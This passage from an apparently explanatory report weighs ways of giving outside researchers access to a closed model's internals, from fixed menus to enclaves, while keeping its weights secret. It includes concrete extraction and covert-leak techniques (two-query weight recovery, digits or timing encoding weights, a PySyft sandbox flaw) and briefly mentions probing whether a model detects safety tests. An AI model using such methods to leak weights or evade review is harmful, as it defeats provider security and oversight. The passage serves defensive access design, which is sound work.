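| The two verbs' logits in every run | 3.1 million | 6.1 MB |
| The effect of each head on each prompt | 1.5 million | 3.1 MB |
| The average effect of each head | 5,120 | 10 KB |

The first row is the most dangerous. If the researcher could also read the stream around each attention sublayer, 9,000 sufficiently varied tokens would be enough to solve for W_O in every layer, a total of 5.4 billion weights. The last row answers the researcher's question with about a millionth of the data. Even if its 10 KB consisted entirely of weights, it would hold less than one neuron's row of W_gate.

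The runs process 46 million tokens, which would take about four and a half hours on one data-centre GPU at the speed assumed earlier for training. The provider has to do this computation whether it returns activations or only summaries, so returning summaries adds little to its costs.

The researcher loses some information. An average effect of 0.1 could mean that a head adds 0.1 on every prompt, or that it adds 10 on three prompts and nothing on the other 297. The second case might be more interesting. Returning the effect on each prompt would distinguish the two cases, and those results would take up 3.1 MB, which is still tiny compared with the model.

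Summaries are less suitable for discovering things that nobody thought to test. Researchers found the odd-one-out head in Claude Haiku 3.5 by looking at its attention patterns on ordinary text. A provider could limit this kind of browsing instead of forbidding it. One head's pattern on a text of 100 tokens has 5,050 entries, so 20 such texts would show about 100,000 numbers, compared with 2.1 million in the query and key matrices that produce them.

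### A menu, reviewed code or free computation

The amount that can leak depends on who writes the analysis.

| Design | What can leave | Research it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Results in forms that the provider chose in advance | Established methods applied to new questions |
| Reviewed custom code | Whatever a reviewer approves, including anything the reviewer overlooks | New methods that a researcher can specify in advance |
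| Free computation | Anything that fits within the limits on size | Almost everything, including open-ended exploration |

A fixed menu of functions is the easiest option to secure because the provider can work out in advance what each one reveals. The public version of HeadVis, which shows precomputed results for selected Claude heads, is a very restrictive example. A more useful menu would let researchers submit their own prompts and choose which head or neuron to ablate.

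However, each extra choice needs a separate check. Suppose the menu includes a function that returns the dot product of a neuron's output weights and a direction the researcher supplies. This would help someone studying whether the neuron promotes a certain concept. But if the output weights are (1, 2), supplying (1, 0) returns 1 and supplying (0, 1) returns 2, so two queries reveal both weights. The provider could accept only directions from its own list of concepts, but this would make the function less useful.

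Researchers disagree about how much a menu could achieve. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. One thought that methods such as causal tracing, which patches activations to locate where a model stores a fact, could produce maps of a model without showing the underlying numbers. Another objected that such maps would still reveal the number and sizes of the model's parts. Both points are right, but a developer with an ordinary architecture may not mind revealing its dimensions. The more serious drawback is that a menu leaves out methods invented after it was written. A menu from 2024 would not have included the J++ lens or RelP, and outsiders could not have used it to invent either method.

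Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, in which auditors write their own code against a mock version of the model and the developer then runs the finished code on the real one. Auditors can debug freely because the mock version contains no secrets. For interpretability, an open model with the same hook points could serve as the mock version. The method suits a planned study better than exploration, because auditors have to wait for another review each time they want to try a new idea.

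A reviewer can overlook a deliberate leak. For example, a script could report a probe's accuracy as 0.8347, where 0.83 is the true accuracy and 47 encodes part of a weight. It could also run for an extra minute if a particular weight is positive. Rounding results and releasing them at fixed times would close these two channels, but an attacker could look for others.

The server that runs the code is another weak point. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-31220* describes a vulnerability in PySyft, OpenMined's software for submitting code to someone else's server. Versions up to 0.9.5 let users submit Python functions for approval but did not check them for dangerous operations such as reading files. After approval, the server ran the code in its own process without proper isolation, so an attacker could take over the server. A flaw like this on a machine that holds a closed model could expose the weights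 file. Approval therefore can't replace a sandbox that stops the code from reading files or opening network connections.

Developers allow their own staff free computation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic that lets researchers run arbitrary code at points inside a large model. Each researcher needs a separate copy of the model, because running several people's arbitrary code on one copy would be unsafe. Free computation allows the most research, but a provider offering it to outsiders would have to rely almost entirely on controlling what leaves the building or the server.

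### Limits on what leaves

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) outlines how NDIF could one day serve closed models. Contracts would forbid weight extraction, and the service would limit outgoing data so tightly that copying a model would take many months or years, even using all users' combined bandwidth. Bau, a co-author of the NNsight paper, argues that researchers could accept such limits because they can work inside NDIF and download very little.

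The numbers support this for large models and small results. With a cap of 100 MB a day across all users, copying the 70B model's 141 GB would take almost four years. The same cap would allow nearly 10,000 ablation studies a day like those counted above, if each returned only the average effects. But it would also let someone copy one layer's W_gate in five days. The cap has to cover everything that leaves the provider's systems, including logs, error messages and trained probes.

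Logs can help a provider identify who is approaching the cap and how. A submitted graph shows which internal values contributed to each result, so the provider could flag a fit between the input and output of the same projection. Someone could disguise the fit by splitting it into several harmless-looking requests. The provider can also use the logs to see everything researchers are trying. An auditor may not want the developer to see test prompts in advance, since the developer could train the model to pass them.

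Bucknall and Trager suggested giving deeper access only to researchers who had earned more trust, under confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's own research could weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each project. They acknowledged that it would be hard to decide fairly who qualifies and what counts as research. Confidentiality could also limit what researchers publish, which would remove much of the benefit to everyone else.

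Contracts and vetting work best alongside technical limits. A university has a reputation to lose and can be sued, but a court order can't retrieve weights that have already spread. Capping how much data researchers receive slows down a dishonest one, which gives the provider time to notice and makes the contract easier to enforce.

A neutral organisation could also run the service. Bau envisaged hosts that compete with neither model developers nor the companies that build on their models. Bucknall and Trager also proposed a trusted third party, but warned that it could breach competition law or concentrate power further in the leading companies. If the host held its own copy of the weights, there would also be another place to steal them from.

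### Working on the provider's premises

A provider could instead invite researchers to its offices and let them use raw activations on a machine with no outside connection. They could explore freely and look at individual heads, much as the company's own staff do. Someone would check their notes and figures before they left. International nuclear inspections are a precedent for letting outsiders examine sensitive equipment in person.

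Copying the 70B model by hand at 1,000 weights a day would take more than 190,000 years. A hidden storage device would be a far greater danger, so the provider would have to search for one or disable the machine's ports. This arrangement suits a few long projects better than a large research programme, because each visitor needs travel, supervision and time on the company's hardware. Visitors also depend on the company's goodwill, which could make them reluctant to publish unwelcome findings.

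### Secure enclaves

A provider could also run the analysis in a secure enclave, the protected processor area described in the previous section. The hardware can sign a statement that identifies the program running inside. The provider and an auditor could agree on a program, load the weights and the auditor's test prompts into the enclave, and release only the final result. This would hide the prompts from the provider and the weights from the auditor.

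Whenever analysis runs on the provider's servers, a researcher who receives 5,120 numbers can't tell from them whether the provider ran the right model, or ran anything at all. If the enclave's signed statement includes a fingerprint of the weights, the researcher can at least confirm that two experiments used the same model. To confirm that the public service also uses that model, the researcher would need a similar statement from that service.

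An enclave protects the computation, but it doesn't make the agreed result safer to release. If the program returns the coefficients of a linear fit to a neuron's pre-activation, the recipient gets the neuron's weights, so the two sides still have to agree on what the program may return. The earlier experiments with protected hardware are only partly relevant here because much of the model ran outside the protected area.

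### What researchers and regulators can use now

Bucknall and Trager recommended in 2023 that developers build research interfaces offering logits, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and more information about each model. They deliberately left out permission to read or change activations because they considered activations too sensitive and the methods that used them too immature. They noted that someone with comprehensive access to activations could fairly easily infer the approximate weights. Interpretability has since become far more useful, but logprobs, which they wanted developers to offer, have become harder to get from the leading closed models.

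No developer of a closed model appears to offer outside researchers a public service for running experiments on the model's activations, even one that returns only summaries. Private arrangements with government institutes or contractors may exist. NDIF's *Get Started* describes free access for researchers to the internals of large models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but all of them have open weights. NDIF shows that the server-side design is practical, but not how well it keeps weights secret, because users can download the same weights elsewhere.

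Regulators have mostly asked for evidence other than activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reviews seven laws and proposals that call for audits or assessments of automated systems, and none of the requirements, as it summarises them, involves activations. The seven include the EU's AI Act, which requires conformity assessments of high-risk systems, and its Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of very large platforms and search engines.

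Article 92 of the AI Act could nevertheless support deeper access. It lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. This seems broad enough to cover server-side experiments on activations, but it doesn't give outside researchers the right to run their own.

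Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always be able to query a model and observe its answers. They propose deciding how much more access auditors need by treating an audit as a statistical test and asking what evidence it requires. This approach works well with summary results. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes safety tests from ordinary use. The provider could run an agreed probe on 1,000 prompts of each kind and return 2,000 scores, about 4 KB at 16 bits each. The regulator would have to trust the probe and trust the provider to run it correctly, but would have no reason to download the activations.
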